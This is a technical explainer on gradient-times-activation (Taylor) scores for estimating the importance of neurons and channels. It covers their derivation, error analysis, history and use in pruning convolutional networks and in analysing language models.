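# Gradient-times-activation scores for the importance of neurons and channels

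## What the score measures and where it comes from

A gradient-times-activation score estimates how much a trained neural network depends on one of its internal components. It multiplies the value that the component outputs on some input by the rate at which the network's error changes as that value changes. The product approximates how much switching the component off would change the error. Engineers use the score in pruning, to decide which parts of a network to delete so that the rest runs faster. Researchers who study language models use it to find the components behind a particular behaviour. Grad-CAM, a method for drawing heat maps over the parts of a picture that matter to an image classifier, uses a closely related score for its weights.

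### Units, loss and removal

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights in the sums are fixed after training.

In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, each layer consists of filters. A filter slides over the incoming grids of numbers and produces one new grid, called a channel or feature map, with an activation at each position. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, divide the filter into kernels, one for each incoming grid. The filter adds the kernels' results together, along with a constant called the bias. In a transformer, the design behind current language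 models, each layer contains a feed-forward block with a wide intermediate layer, and each coordinate of that intermediate layer is a hidden unit. "Unit" is the general word for any component, whether channel or hidden unit, that one can score and switch off by itself.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight (together these derivatives form the gradient) and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. A backward pass computes these derivatives by starting at the loss and working back through the layers with the chain rule. Along the way, it also computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every activation. Training uses these activation derivatives only as intermediate results, but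 the score multiplies them by the activations, which the forward pass has already computed.

Removing a unit means replacing its activation with a reference value, usually zero, and running the network again. The loss change is the loss after removal minus the loss before. If it is positive, the unit was reducing the loss.

The loss change of every unit can be measured directly, but this takes a lot of computation. Pruning researchers call the resulting ranking the oracle. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, count 4,224 channels in the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, so one oracle ranking takes 4,224 evaluations over the data. Finding the best set of channels to delete, rather than ranking them one by one, would take $2^{4224}$ evaluations. Language models have many more units. Mishra (2026),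 in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, counts 8,960 hidden units per layer and 250,880 in all in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Larger models have millions of neurons, which *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives as the reason for not masking them one at a time.

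A backward pass avoids the repetition. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the gradient of a single number takes less than six times as much computation as the number itself, and typically two to three times, however many variables there are. The research group Epoch AI gets a similar figure by counting arithmetic operations. The backward pass typically takes twice as many as the forward pass, so the two together equal three forward passes. By that estimate, scoring all of VGG-16's channels takes about 1/1,400 as much computation as the oracle, and scoring the hidden units in Mishra's model takes about 1/80,000 as much. The method does need more memory, because the activations must be stored until the backward pass reaches them. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026)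 chose the score because a more careful method, which needs several passes per example, would have taken too much computation to score every neuron in models of 4 to 20 billion parameters.

### Deriving the score

Take a unit with a single activation $h$ on a given input, and write $L(h)$ for the loss as a function of that activation, with the input and all the weights held constant. The forward pass gives $L(h)$ and the backward pass gives the slope $dL/dh$ at the same point. What one wants is $L(0)$. A Taylor expansion around the current activation, evaluated at zero, gives

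$$L(0) = L(h) - h\,\frac{dL}{dh} + R,$$

and therefore

$$\text{loss change} = L(0) - L(h) = -\,h\,\frac{dL}{dh} + R.$$

The product $h \cdot dL/dh$ is the Taylor score. With its sign reversed it is the first-order estimate of the loss change: follow the tangent at $h$ in a straight line until the activation reaches zero, and read off the height. The remainder $R$ is everything that the straight line misses. If the loss is twice differentiable along the way, Lagrange's form of the remainder is

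$$R = \frac{h^2}{2}\,L''(\xi) \quad \text{for some } \xi \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } h.$$

So the error grows with the square of the activation and with the curvature of the loss at some point on the path, which may not be the network's current point. In a ReLU network, the slope can also jump where a later unit switches on or off, and the error then includes these jumps too.

A score can be zero because the activation is already zero, in which case setting it to zero changes nothing and the estimate is exact. The score is also zero when the activation is large but the gradient is zero. The loss is then flat only for small changes in the activation, and may change considerably as the activation is reduced to zero.

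Molchanov and colleagues write out the remainder and then neglect it, mainly because of the computation it would take. They add that the ReLU tends to make the second-order term smaller. That is reasonable for the layers, because a ReLU is piecewise linear, but the loss at the end of the network is curved whatever activation the layers use.

The sign of the score varies between papers, mostly because they differentiate different quantities. Onami and colleagues use the probability of the correct answer instead of the loss, so activation times gradient directly estimates the drop in probability after removal, with no minus sign. The same algebra applies to changes other than setting the activation to zero. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) estimates the effect of adding any amount $\delta$ to a neuron as the gradient times $\delta$, and removal is the case $\delta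 = -h$.

A channel has many activations $h_1, \dots, h_M$, one for each position in its grid, and removal sets them all to zero together. The tidiest way to handle this is a gate: a multiplier $g$ on the channel's whole output. At $g = 1$ the network is unchanged, and at $g = 0$ the channel is gone. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\right|_{g=1} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_m}.$$

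This is the same Taylor score, summed over positions. The gate is used to derive the score and doesn't have to be built into the network or moved from 1. One derivative, taken at the intact network, approximates the effect of lowering the gate from 1 to 0. The remainder is half the second derivative with respect to the gate, at some gate value between 0 and 1. That second derivative includes interactions between the channel's positions, which a position-by-position derivation would not show.

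The gate derivative also equals the sum, over a filter's weights and bias, of each parameter times its gradient. This is because doubling all of these parameters doubles the filter's output, and a ReLU preserves the doubling, so changing the gate is equivalent to scaling the parameters. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity to compute importance from quantities already available during ordinary training. The identity also connects the score for a unit to an older argument about weights, discussed below.

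### Three units and one logit

A small example shows how accurate the tangent approximation is. Suppose a network chooses between two classes using a single logit $s$, which gives the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and a loss of $\log(1+e^{-s})$. Three units feed directly into the logit and contribute 4, 0.5 and −1, so $s = 3.5$. The probability of the correct class is then 0.97, and the loss is 0.030.

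The slope of the loss at $s = 3.5$ is −0.0293. Each unit's contribution adds directly to the logit, so the slope is the same for all three units, and removing a contribution changes the loss by an estimated 0.0293 times that contribution. The measured loss change comes from removing the contribution and recomputing the loss.

| Contribution | Logit after removal | Estimated loss change | Measured loss change |
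|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.117 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.015 | 0.0188 |
| −1 | 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.0187 |

For the largest unit, the estimate is too small by a factor of eight. Removing the unit changes the network's decision from a confident correct answer to a wrong one, but the tangent at $s = 3.5$ doesn't reflect this because the loss is almost flat there. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is 0.028 at $s = 3.5$ but 0.25 at $s = 0$, and the removal moves the logit past 0, through the region where the loss curves most. The remainder is 0.827, seven times the estimate.

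The estimates for the two smaller units are off by less, but their errors matter more for ranking units by absolute size. This loss curves upwards everywhere, so the remainder is positive for all three units. The helpful unit with contribution 0.5 is therefore more important than its estimate, and the harmful unit with contribution −1 is less harmful. By estimated absolute size, the harmful unit ranks second and the helpful one third. The measured order is narrowly reversed, with 0.0188 for the helpful unit and 0.0187 for the harmful one. Deleting the unit with the smallest absolute score would remove a helpful unit and raise the loss. If the signs are kept, the estimated and measured orders agree for all three units. The eightfold error doesn't affect the ranking, because the largest unit is still the largest.

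If the score is computed for the logit $s$ instead of the loss, the slope with respect to each contribution is 1 and the scores are 4, 0.5 and −1. These are exactly the amounts by which the logit falls when each unit is removed, because the logit is a plain sum of the contributions. The error in the loss scores in this example therefore comes entirely from the curvature of the loss. In a deep network, most units reach the logit only through further nonlinear layers, and the curvature of those layers generally makes the logit scores inexact too. The user chooses which quantity to differentiate, and it need not be an output. Hamblin and colleagues replaced the loss with the activation of a chosen feature inside the network to find which kernels that feature depends on.

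### From gates to channels, 1989 to 2016

The oldest form of the score uses a gate, a coefficient on each unit's output. In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a complete pass through the training set for every unit, so they approximated it by minus the derivative of the error with respect to the coefficient, which they described as the unit's attentional strength, at 1. They assumed explicitly that the slope stays roughly the same as the coefficient falls from 1 to 0. Because the derivative fluctuated strongly during training, they smoothed it by adding 80 per cent of the old value to 20 per cent of the new one at each update.

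Their networks had only a handful of units, so they could compare the estimates with measured relevance. In one task, a single input was enough for a perfect answer, and three others had varying or no correlation with the answer. The measured relevance of the sufficient input was 5.36, but the estimate was 0.46. This more than tenfold underestimate was worse than the one in the example above, but the important unit again ranked first.

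A second task shows when the ranking does suffer. A network with two hidden units learned a rule that covered fifteen of sixteen cases and an exception that covered the remaining one, with one hidden unit for each. When Mozer and Smolensky took the derivative of the squared error, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, although the rule unit should have scored higher. The slope of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target. The network always learned the exception last, so it had some error left on that case and almost none on the other fifteen, and the one case dominated the score. Mozer and Smolensky therefore ran a separate backward pass with the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink in this way. The scores became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit, averaged over 100 repetitions. The confident classifier above has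 the same problem, since a nearly flat loss hides how much the network relies on a unit, and using the logit instead of the loss is a similar fix.

The first-order term then dropped out of the best-known pruning method of the period. In 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to delete individual weights rather than units, and began from the same Taylor series, this time in the weights. They argued that pruning takes place after training has converged. At a minimum of the training error the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, so the first-order term vanishes and the second-order term is the first one with anything to contribute. The full matrix of second derivatives had 6.5 million entries for a network of 2,600 parameters, too many to compute, so they kept only its diagonal. The saliency of a weight $u_k$ came out as

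$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial u_k^2}\,u_k^2,$$

where $E$ is the training error. On a network for reading handwritten digits, the sum of the saliencies predicted the actual increase in error well until about 800 of the 2,578 parameters had gone. The successor method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, which *Second order derivatives for network pruning* introduced, objected to the diagonal matrix but went on treating the linear term as zero.

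Convergence is an idealisation, and many people deliberately stop training early to keep the network from fitting noise. In *Early Brain Damage*, published later in the 1990s, Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann pointed out that the first-order term is not zero before convergence, and restored it as minus the weight times its gradient. They also added a third term for the improvement that further training of the weight would have brought. They tested this on three small data sets, deleting half of all weights and retraining the networks. The version with all three terms had the lowest test error on each data set. Adding only the first-order term to Optimal Brain Damage lowered the test error on one data set and raised it slightly on the other two. The differences were all small, and the experiment gives only weak support for the first-order term.

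The objection from convergence also applies to whole units, because the gate derivative equals the sum of weight times gradient. If the gradient of every weight averages to zero over the training set, so does the signed Taylor score of every filter, and ranking filters by that average would rank only noise. The scores on individual examples are still nonzero, positive on some and negative on others. Molchanov and colleagues, who brought the first-order term back for channels in 2016, therefore take the absolute value of the score on each example before averaging. If a channel's scores follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so a channel ranks high if its first-order effect varies a lot between examples.

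Taking the absolute value keeps the score useful but changes what it measures. Activation times gradient estimates the change in loss from removing a channel. Averaging its absolute value over examples estimates the size of that change on a typical example, whether the loss rises or falls. A channel can therefore score as important even if removing it lowers the loss on some examples as much as it raises it on others. Molchanov and colleagues justify the absolute value by its results in a procedure that deletes channels one at a time and trains the network a little between deletions.

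They also credit a similar score that had appeared independently. Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015), in *Perforated CNNs*, wanted to speed up convolutional layers by computing the output at only some positions and filling each gap with the nearest computed value. To choose the positions, they defined the "impact" of a position as the absolute value of activation times gradient, summed over all channels at that position and averaged over the training set. Summing the same products over positions instead of channels gives channel scores. Their derivation sets the missing activation to zero, but the method fills it with a neighbour's value, so the score does not exactly estimate the effect of the operation they performed. In tests on single layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, impact gave the best choice of positions in the second convolutional layer, while a grid chosen without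 gradients did very well in the third.

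## Choosing the output, the reference value and the way scores are added up

Computing a Taylor score requires three choices: which quantity to differentiate, what value to give the removed unit, and at what stage of the averaging to discard the sign. Papers that use activation times gradient differ on all three, and each choice can change which units rank lowest.

### Loss, probability or logits

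A classifier produces one logit per class, and a language model produces one per token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the network gives to the correct answer, so choosing the log-probability as the output is the same as choosing the loss with its sign reversed. Li and Subramani (2026) differentiate the log-probability of the correct answer, summed over the answer's tokens, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*

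Write $s_c$ for the correct logit and $s_j$ for the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to a unit's activation is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = -(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h} - \sum_{j \neq c} q_j\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial h}\right), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p},$$

where $q_j$ is the share of wrong answer $j$ in the leftover probability. The bracket is the rate at which the unit raises the correct logit relative to a weighted average of the wrong ones. The factor $1-p$ in front of it is the reason why loss gradients shrink on examples that the network already predicts well. If a unit has the same activation and the same effect on the logits in two examples, one with $p = 0.5$ and one with $p = 0.99$, its score on the first is fifty times its score on the second. In an average over a data set, the uncertain examples dominate. The rule and exception units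 of Mozer and Smolensky came out in the wrong order for the same reason, though with a squared error.

The factor $1-p$ can become very small. For their 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on photographs of 200 bird species until its average training loss was 0.00461. This loss corresponds to a probability of about 0.995 for the correct species, so $1-p$ is about 0.005 on a typical training image. Onami and colleagues differentiate the probability itself, which replaces this factor with $p(1-p)$. That factor also shrinks when the network is confidently wrong.

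Some of this shrinkage is appropriate. With two classes, removing a unit raises the loss by only 0.0003 if it lowers the correct logit's lead from 10 to 8, but by 0.57 if it lowers the lead from 2 to 0. A score based on logits would be 2 in both cases. The loss is the better guide for pruning, because in the first case the correct logit still leads by a wide margin without the unit. The loss gradient is misleading when removing a unit eliminates the whole lead, as happened with the largest of the three units in the earlier example.

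Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so if the output is a single logit, a unit that raises every logit by 3 gets a score of 3 without affecting the answer. Subtracting a wrong answer's logit from the correct one cancels this common part. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked language models whether statements were true or false and measured the average logit of several spellings of the right verdict minus the same average for the wrong verdict. They avoided the softmax because it would have made the measured effect depend on the rest of the vocabulary. However, a logit difference requires someone to choose the wrong answer, and if removing a unit makes the model produce some third word, the difference between "true" and "false" may not change at all. A logit difference therefore suits a question with two candidate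 answers, and the loss suits pruning, where every output counts. With a language model, one must also decide at which tokens to read the output, which matters most for models that reason at length before answering.

### The value that replaces the activation

The Taylor expansion works for any reference value $r$, not only for zero:

$$L(r) - L(h) \approx (r - h)\,\frac{dL}{dh}.$$

The gradient does not depend on $r$, so once the activations and gradients are in memory, changing the reference from zero to the unit's average takes one subtraction. Using the unit's value on another input takes one more forward pass.

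Zero is the natural reference value if an engineer will delete the unit and change nothing else. But a unit may have a large activation that hardly varies, and Mozer and Smolensky pointed out that a bias in the next layer could replace such a unit. If the activation is always 10 and the outgoing weight is 0.3, the unit adds 3 to the next sum on every input, and adding 3 to the bias does the same. Such a unit can get a high score when the reference is zero, but its score is zero when the reference is its mean activation. The zero score is correct provided that the engineer adjusts the bias.

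Evci (2018) built a pruning method on this idea in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*. Evci defined a unit's mean replacement penalty as the change in loss when the unit is replaced by its mean, called units with a low penalty dead, and used the first-order estimate to find them with little computation. Pruning whole units and adding the effect of their means to the next layer's biases made a small network for handwritten digits five times smaller.

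The mean is also the best constant under certain conditions, which *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) sets out. Suppose that the gradient at the unit is zero on every example and that the loss has the same curvature $c$ everywhere. Replacing the activation with a constant $r$ then changes the average loss by

$$\frac{c}{2}\left[\operatorname{Var}(h) + (r - \bar h)^2\right],$$

which is smallest when $r$ is the mean $\bar h$. Setting the unit to zero adds $c\,\bar h^2/2$ to that minimum. The condition on the gradients is strong, however. Training adjusts weights, which all examples share, and convergence in the weights makes only averages of gradients vanish. If just the average gradient at the unit is zero, the mean is still the best constant, but the loss change gains a correction, minus the average of activation times gradient, so variance alone no longer gives the ranking. In that case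 every constant reference also has the same first-order estimate when one averages with signs, because $r$ multiplies an average gradient of zero. The choice between zero and the mean then affects a signed average only through the remainder, though it still affects scores that drop the sign example by example.

When the reference value comes from another input, the score has a narrower meaning. It estimates, to first order, what would happen if the unit behaved as it does on that other input. This method is called attribution patching. For multiple-choice science questions, Li and Subramani use the same question with its answer options reordered as the other input. A unit with the same activation under both orders scores exactly zero, even if the model could not answer without it. The scores are therefore useful for finding units that track the position of the correct option, but they would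 be a poor basis for deciding which units to delete.

Ahmad and colleagues put the different replacements for a neuron's activation on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false one in the same wording and record the neuron's activation on both. The activation on the statement itself is +1, the midpoint of the pair is 0 and the activation on the partner is −1. If a neuron has activation 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement puts it at −4. This moves it toward "false", but two and a half times as far as using the partner's activation would. On the false statement, zero is at +4, so setting the neuron to zero moves it further from its value for "true" and exaggerates the signal that was meant to be removed. The mean lies near the midpoint if the data are balanced, but it can still land far from 0 for a pair with nearly equal activations,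 because the scale divides by the difference between them. The experimenter therefore doesn't control the size of the change when the reference is zero, the mean or a randomly drawn input, because it depends on the data.

This matters because a first-order estimate extends a straight line. In four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons that carried the verdict and measured the contributions of units in later layers. These contributions varied almost linearly between +1 and −1 and levelled off beyond −1. A straight line is therefore more likely to predict the effect of a swap, which stays within that range, than the effect of setting a value to zero when zero is far outside it.

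Experiments give conflicting results on how much the reference value matters. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examines attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, in models trained to reason. Zeroing a head removes both its average output and its variation around that average, whereas inserting the mean removes only the variation. In preliminary tests that replaced heads' outputs with their means, performance fell from about 60 to about 50 both for a set of heads associated with reasoning and for a set from the base model, so the test barely distinguished the two sets. The sets may differ mainly in their average output, or the inputs used to compute the averages may have been a poor match for the task.

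Li and Subramani found closer agreement. They selected sets of components that mattered for six tasks in five models, then removed each set in two ways, replacing its values with zeros or with averages over altered prompts. Across 180 combinations of model, task and removed set, the two accuracy drops had a correlation of 0.97 for sets of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. For sets of hidden units, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the units were selected. These sets contained hundreds or thousands of units, so differences between the two removals for individual units can cancel. The sets were also the same for both removals, so the correlations don't measure how much a ranking would change with the reference value used in the score.

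### Where to drop the sign

A channel has a product of activation and gradient at every position of every image. These products are summed over positions and over images, and one can take an absolute value or a square before or after each sum. The sum over positions should keep the signs, as the gate derivative does. If the products at two positions of one image are +0.4 and −0.4, they cancel to first order. Taking absolute values first would give 0.8, as if the two effects could not offset each other.

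When combining scores over images, it can be useful to average either before or after taking absolute values. If the products are +0.4 on one image and −0.4 on another, averaging first gives 0, and taking absolute values first gives 0.4. The first result estimates the change in average loss, but it doesn't show that the channel affects both images. Taking absolute values first shows the size of the effect without its direction, so a channel that always helps and one that always harms can get the same score.

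Three published scores resolve this differently. Here $y$ is the gate derivative on one image, which is the sum of activation times gradient over all positions. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues divided $|y|$ by the number of positions and averaged the result over images. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues averaged $y$ over a batch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step, and then squared the average. Fisher pruning, which Theis and colleagues proposed in 2018, squares $y$ on each image and takes half the average of the squares. The table applies these rules to one batch of ten images and three imaginary channels, each with a single position.

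| Score | +0.4 on five images, −0.4 on five | +0.4 on all ten | 2 on one image, 0 on nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average of absolute values (2016) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Square of the batch average (2019) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Half the average square (Fisher pruning) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The channel that matters on a single image ranks last by absolute values. Fisher pruning ranks it first because squaring gives extra weight to rare, large effects. The channel with alternating signs ties for first by absolute values but ranks last by the squared batch average.

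The result of squaring a batch average depends on the batch size $B$. If $y$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and the images are independent, the expected score is

$$\mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

If $\mu = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the spread contributes a hundred times as much as the mean with one image per batch. With 256 images, it contributes less than half as much as the mean. Molchanov and colleagues used this batch size to prune classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They worked with batches because computing the score from weight gradients, which the backward pass has already combined over the batch, let them avoid storing activations.

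They also tried squaring each image's derivative separately, and compared both versions with the oracle on two deep ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-101, the average rank correlation within layers was 0.87 for the batch version and 0.82 for the per-image version. On DenseNet-201, the per-image version did better, with 0.90 against 0.85. The batch version has a built-in advantage in this comparison, because the oracle averages the loss change over images before squaring it, and the batch version also averages before squaring, though only within each batch.

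### Why a quantity that averages to zero can rank channels

The 2016 case for absolute values rests on the formula given earlier for normally distributed scores, $E|y| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$, which stays above zero at convergence although the mean of $y$ does not. This value is proportional to the standard deviation, not to the variance as Molchanov and colleagues state. The error doesn't affect a plain ranking, since $\sigma$ and $\sigma^2$ put channels in the same order. It matters when one rescales scores between layers or combines them with another quantity, such as the term for required computation that Molchanov and colleagues subtract from the score.

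The assumption of normality is more doubtful. The factor $1-p$ should make $y$ tiny on most training images and large on a few uncertain ones. In an extreme case, $y$ is 0 on 99 per cent of images and +10 or −10, equally often, on the rest. Its standard deviation is 1, but the average of $|y|$ is 0.1, an eighth of what the formula predicts. Two channels with equal spread can therefore get very different scores. Without normality, we can conclude only that the average of $|y|$ never exceeds the root mean square of $y$, and that it is zero only if $y$ is zero on every image.

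There is also the question of why a large spread should mean that removal does harm. For this Molchanov and colleagues relied mainly on their results, but Fisher information, a standard quantity in statistics, supplies an argument. The Fisher information of a gate is the expected square of the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the gate, with labels drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. A standard identity equates it with the expected second derivative of the loss. Putting that into the Taylor series for closing the gate gives

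$$\text{average loss change} \approx -E[y] + \tfrac{1}{2}E\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial g^2}\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}E[y^2],$$

where the first term drops out at convergence. The average square of a first derivative thus stands in for a second derivative that nobody has to compute, and this is where the half in Fisher pruning comes from. When the mean of $y$ is zero, $E[y^2]$ is its variance, a connection that Molchanov and colleagues drew in 2019. If $y$ is also normal, the absolute score ranks channels exactly as Fisher pruning does. A score derived from the first-order term then works, at convergence, as a stand-in for the second-order term.

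The identity holds only if the labels are as unpredictable as the network's probabilities imply. Suppose there are two classes and the gate changes the logit linearly. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$. The squared slope is $(1-p)^2$ when the label is the class with probability $p$ and $p^2$ when it is the other, so its average under the network's probabilities is also $p(1-p)$. But on a memorised training image with $p = 0.99$, the label is always the expected one, so the squared slope is 0.0001 and underestimates the second derivative, 0.0099, by a factor of 99. This probably happens with VGG-16 on the bird photographs, where the training loss is 0.00461 but the test accuracy is only 72.2 per cent. An equal shortfall for every channel would not change the ranking, but the shortfall varies between images, and different channels matter on different images.

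Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2020), in *Composition of Saliency Metrics for Pruning with a Myopic Oracle*, point out that the derivations of the two scores contradict each other, because the absolute score's neglects second-order terms and the Fisher score's neglects first-order ones. A converged network may also stop being converged as pruning damages it, so the better assumption can change during pruning. To compare the scores, they removed channels one at a time, without retraining, until accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had fallen by five percentage points. In a small network designed for that data set, they could remove 16 per cent of the convolution weights with the absolute score and 39 per cent with the Fisher score. The absolute score did better in LeNet-5, an older and smaller design, with 33 per cent against 22. In AlexNet the figures were 49 and 43,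 a difference within the margins of error. Some of these differences may come from scale rather than from squaring, since the 2016 absolute score divides by the number of positions in a channel and the Fisher score doesn't.

### The smallest change or the lowest loss

In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues compared two orders for deleting channels from the bird classifier, and found that ranking channels by the absolute change in loss kept training accuracy higher than ranking them by the signed change. They measured how removing each channel changed the training loss, so errors in the Taylor estimate did not affect the comparison. They then deleted channels in a fixed order, without retraining or measuring again. One order, oracle-loss, started with the lowest signed change, so channels whose removal reduced the loss went first. The other, oracle-abs, started with the change closest to zero. It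 seems sensible to start with removals that lower the loss, and the result surprised them. They suggested that large changes in either direction add up and make the network unstable.

The low starting loss helps to explain the result. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so no removal could improve the training loss by more than 0.00461. The signed order ranked channels by these tiny gains, so it deleted some that had a noticeable effect on the network before others that had almost none. The test supports ignoring the sign of the change over the whole data set, but it does not directly support taking absolute values image by image, as the 2016 score does, because oracle-abs averages over images first.

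Deleting a neuron that lowers the score in the intact network may also become harmful after other units are removed. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, Ahmad and colleagues found a neuron that worked against the correct verdict, contributing −2.1 to the logit difference. When they reversed the signal in two earlier neurons strongly enough, its contribution rose to +3.9. A signed ranking of the intact model would put such a neuron among the first to delete, although the model might come to depend on it after other units were removed.

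In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues ran into the same problem with estimated scores. They applied Optimal Brain Damage, the second-order method of Le Cun and colleagues, to ResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.79 per cent accuracy. After squaring, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the oracle over all layers, close to the 0.92 of the first-order score. But the method pruned the network poorly when they used the signed scores, as Le Cun and colleagues had prescribed, and did no retraining. On a much smaller network, it had done about as well as the oracle. The original derivation assumes that the network is at a minimum of the training error, where no second derivative is negative. In ResNet-18 some were negative, and the signed ranking put the affected channels first for deletion. Molchanov and colleagues attribute the failure to the sign, which fits the result with measured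 changes, but they report no pruning run with the squared Optimal Brain Damage scores, which would have isolated the sign's effect.

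## Scoring and pruning convolutional channels

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues built a procedure for pruning convolutional networks based on the Taylor score, and they revised it in 2019. In the 2016 version, scores had to be rescaled before they could be compared across layers. The 2019 version needs no rescaling, but its scores become nearly useless if one takes the derivative on the wrong side of a normalisation step. Short derivations explain much of both problems.

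### The 2016 procedure

The procedure works best on a classifier that already knows a large, general collection of images and now has to perform a narrower task, such as telling 200 bird species apart. Such a network probably has many channels that the narrower task does not need. Molchanov and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the network on the new task until the loss stops falling. For the bird classifier this took 60 passes through nearly 6,000 training images.
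2. Compute every channel's Taylor score on training images, averaging over positions and dropping the sign image by image.
3. Rescale within each layer: divide each channel's score by the square root of the sum of all squared scores in its layer.
4. Subtract a penalty for the computation that the channel requires, so that expensive channels go sooner.
5. Delete the channel with the lowest result in the whole network.
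6. Train the remaining weights briefly. The bird classifier got 30 updates on 32 images each.
7. Return to step 2, and stop when the network is small enough or its accuracy has fallen too far.

The optional penalty equals 0.001 times the number of operations, in millions, that a filter needs to produce its channel. In VGG-16 this number is 57.8 for the second layer and 1.8 for the last few, so the penalties are 0.058 and 0.0018. After step 3, the root-mean-square score in a layer of $C$ channels is $1/\sqrt{C}$, which is 0.125 for the 64 channels of the second layer and 0.044 for the 512 channels of the last. The penalty therefore reduces a typical score by nearly half in the second layer and by 4 per cent in the last.

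Deleting one channel at a time could miss a group of channels that can be removed together with little harm. In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues tested this on the first layer of a small network, which has only 16 filters, by measuring the loss for every possible combination of deleted channels. As long as they deleted only a few, the best combination was not significantly better than the one found by repeatedly deleting the least harmful channel.

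### Agreement with the oracle

To test the score itself, Molchanov and colleagues took the bird classifier and compared oracle-abs, the ranking by absolute change in loss, with rankings from several scores that need less computation. The first column of the table gives the rank correlation within each layer, averaged over the 13 layers. The other two columns give the correlation when the channels of all layers are ranked together, before and after the rescaling in step 3.

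| Score | Within layers | All layers, raw | All layers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor score | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Weight norm | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Within layers, the Taylor score agreed best with the oracle in every layer but the last, where mean activation tied with it. Its correlation with the oracle ranged from 0.95 in the first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to compute in the paper's implementation, though according to the paper a better implementation could narrow the gap to 50 per cent.

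Mean activation alone works fairly well as a score, and it has more in common with the Taylor score at the bottom of the ranking. Among the tenth of channels with the lowest Taylor scores, the Taylor score followed the size of the activation much more closely than the size of the gradient, so the first channels pruned are mostly weakly active ones. Even so, adding mean activation to the Taylor score, with the best weighting a search found, barely raised the correlation with the oracle.

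The results were similar for three other fine-tuned networks, with correlations within layers between 0.60 and 0.81. The exception was AlexNet on ImageNet, the only network in the comparison still doing its original task. Within layers, the Taylor score, Optimal Brain Damage and the weight norm were nearly equal at 0.58, 0.58 and 0.57. Across all layers, the raw weight norm reached 0.67 and Optimal Brain Damage 0.72, but the Taylor score reached only 0.55 even after rescaling. The weight norm takes the least computation, since it needs no data and no backward pass, yet here it correlated better with the oracle than the Taylor score did. Its advantage came from comparisons between layers, since rescaling lowered its correlation to 0.44.

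Noise in the score may cause some of its disagreement with the oracle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Speeding up Convolutional Networks Pruning with Coarse Ranking*, computed the Taylor ranking of the same network twice with the same settings. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but only 0.78 for VGG-16 on the bird photographs and 0.69 for VGG-16 on ImageNet. When two runs correlate at only 0.78, either ranking is unlikely to have a much higher correlation with the oracle.

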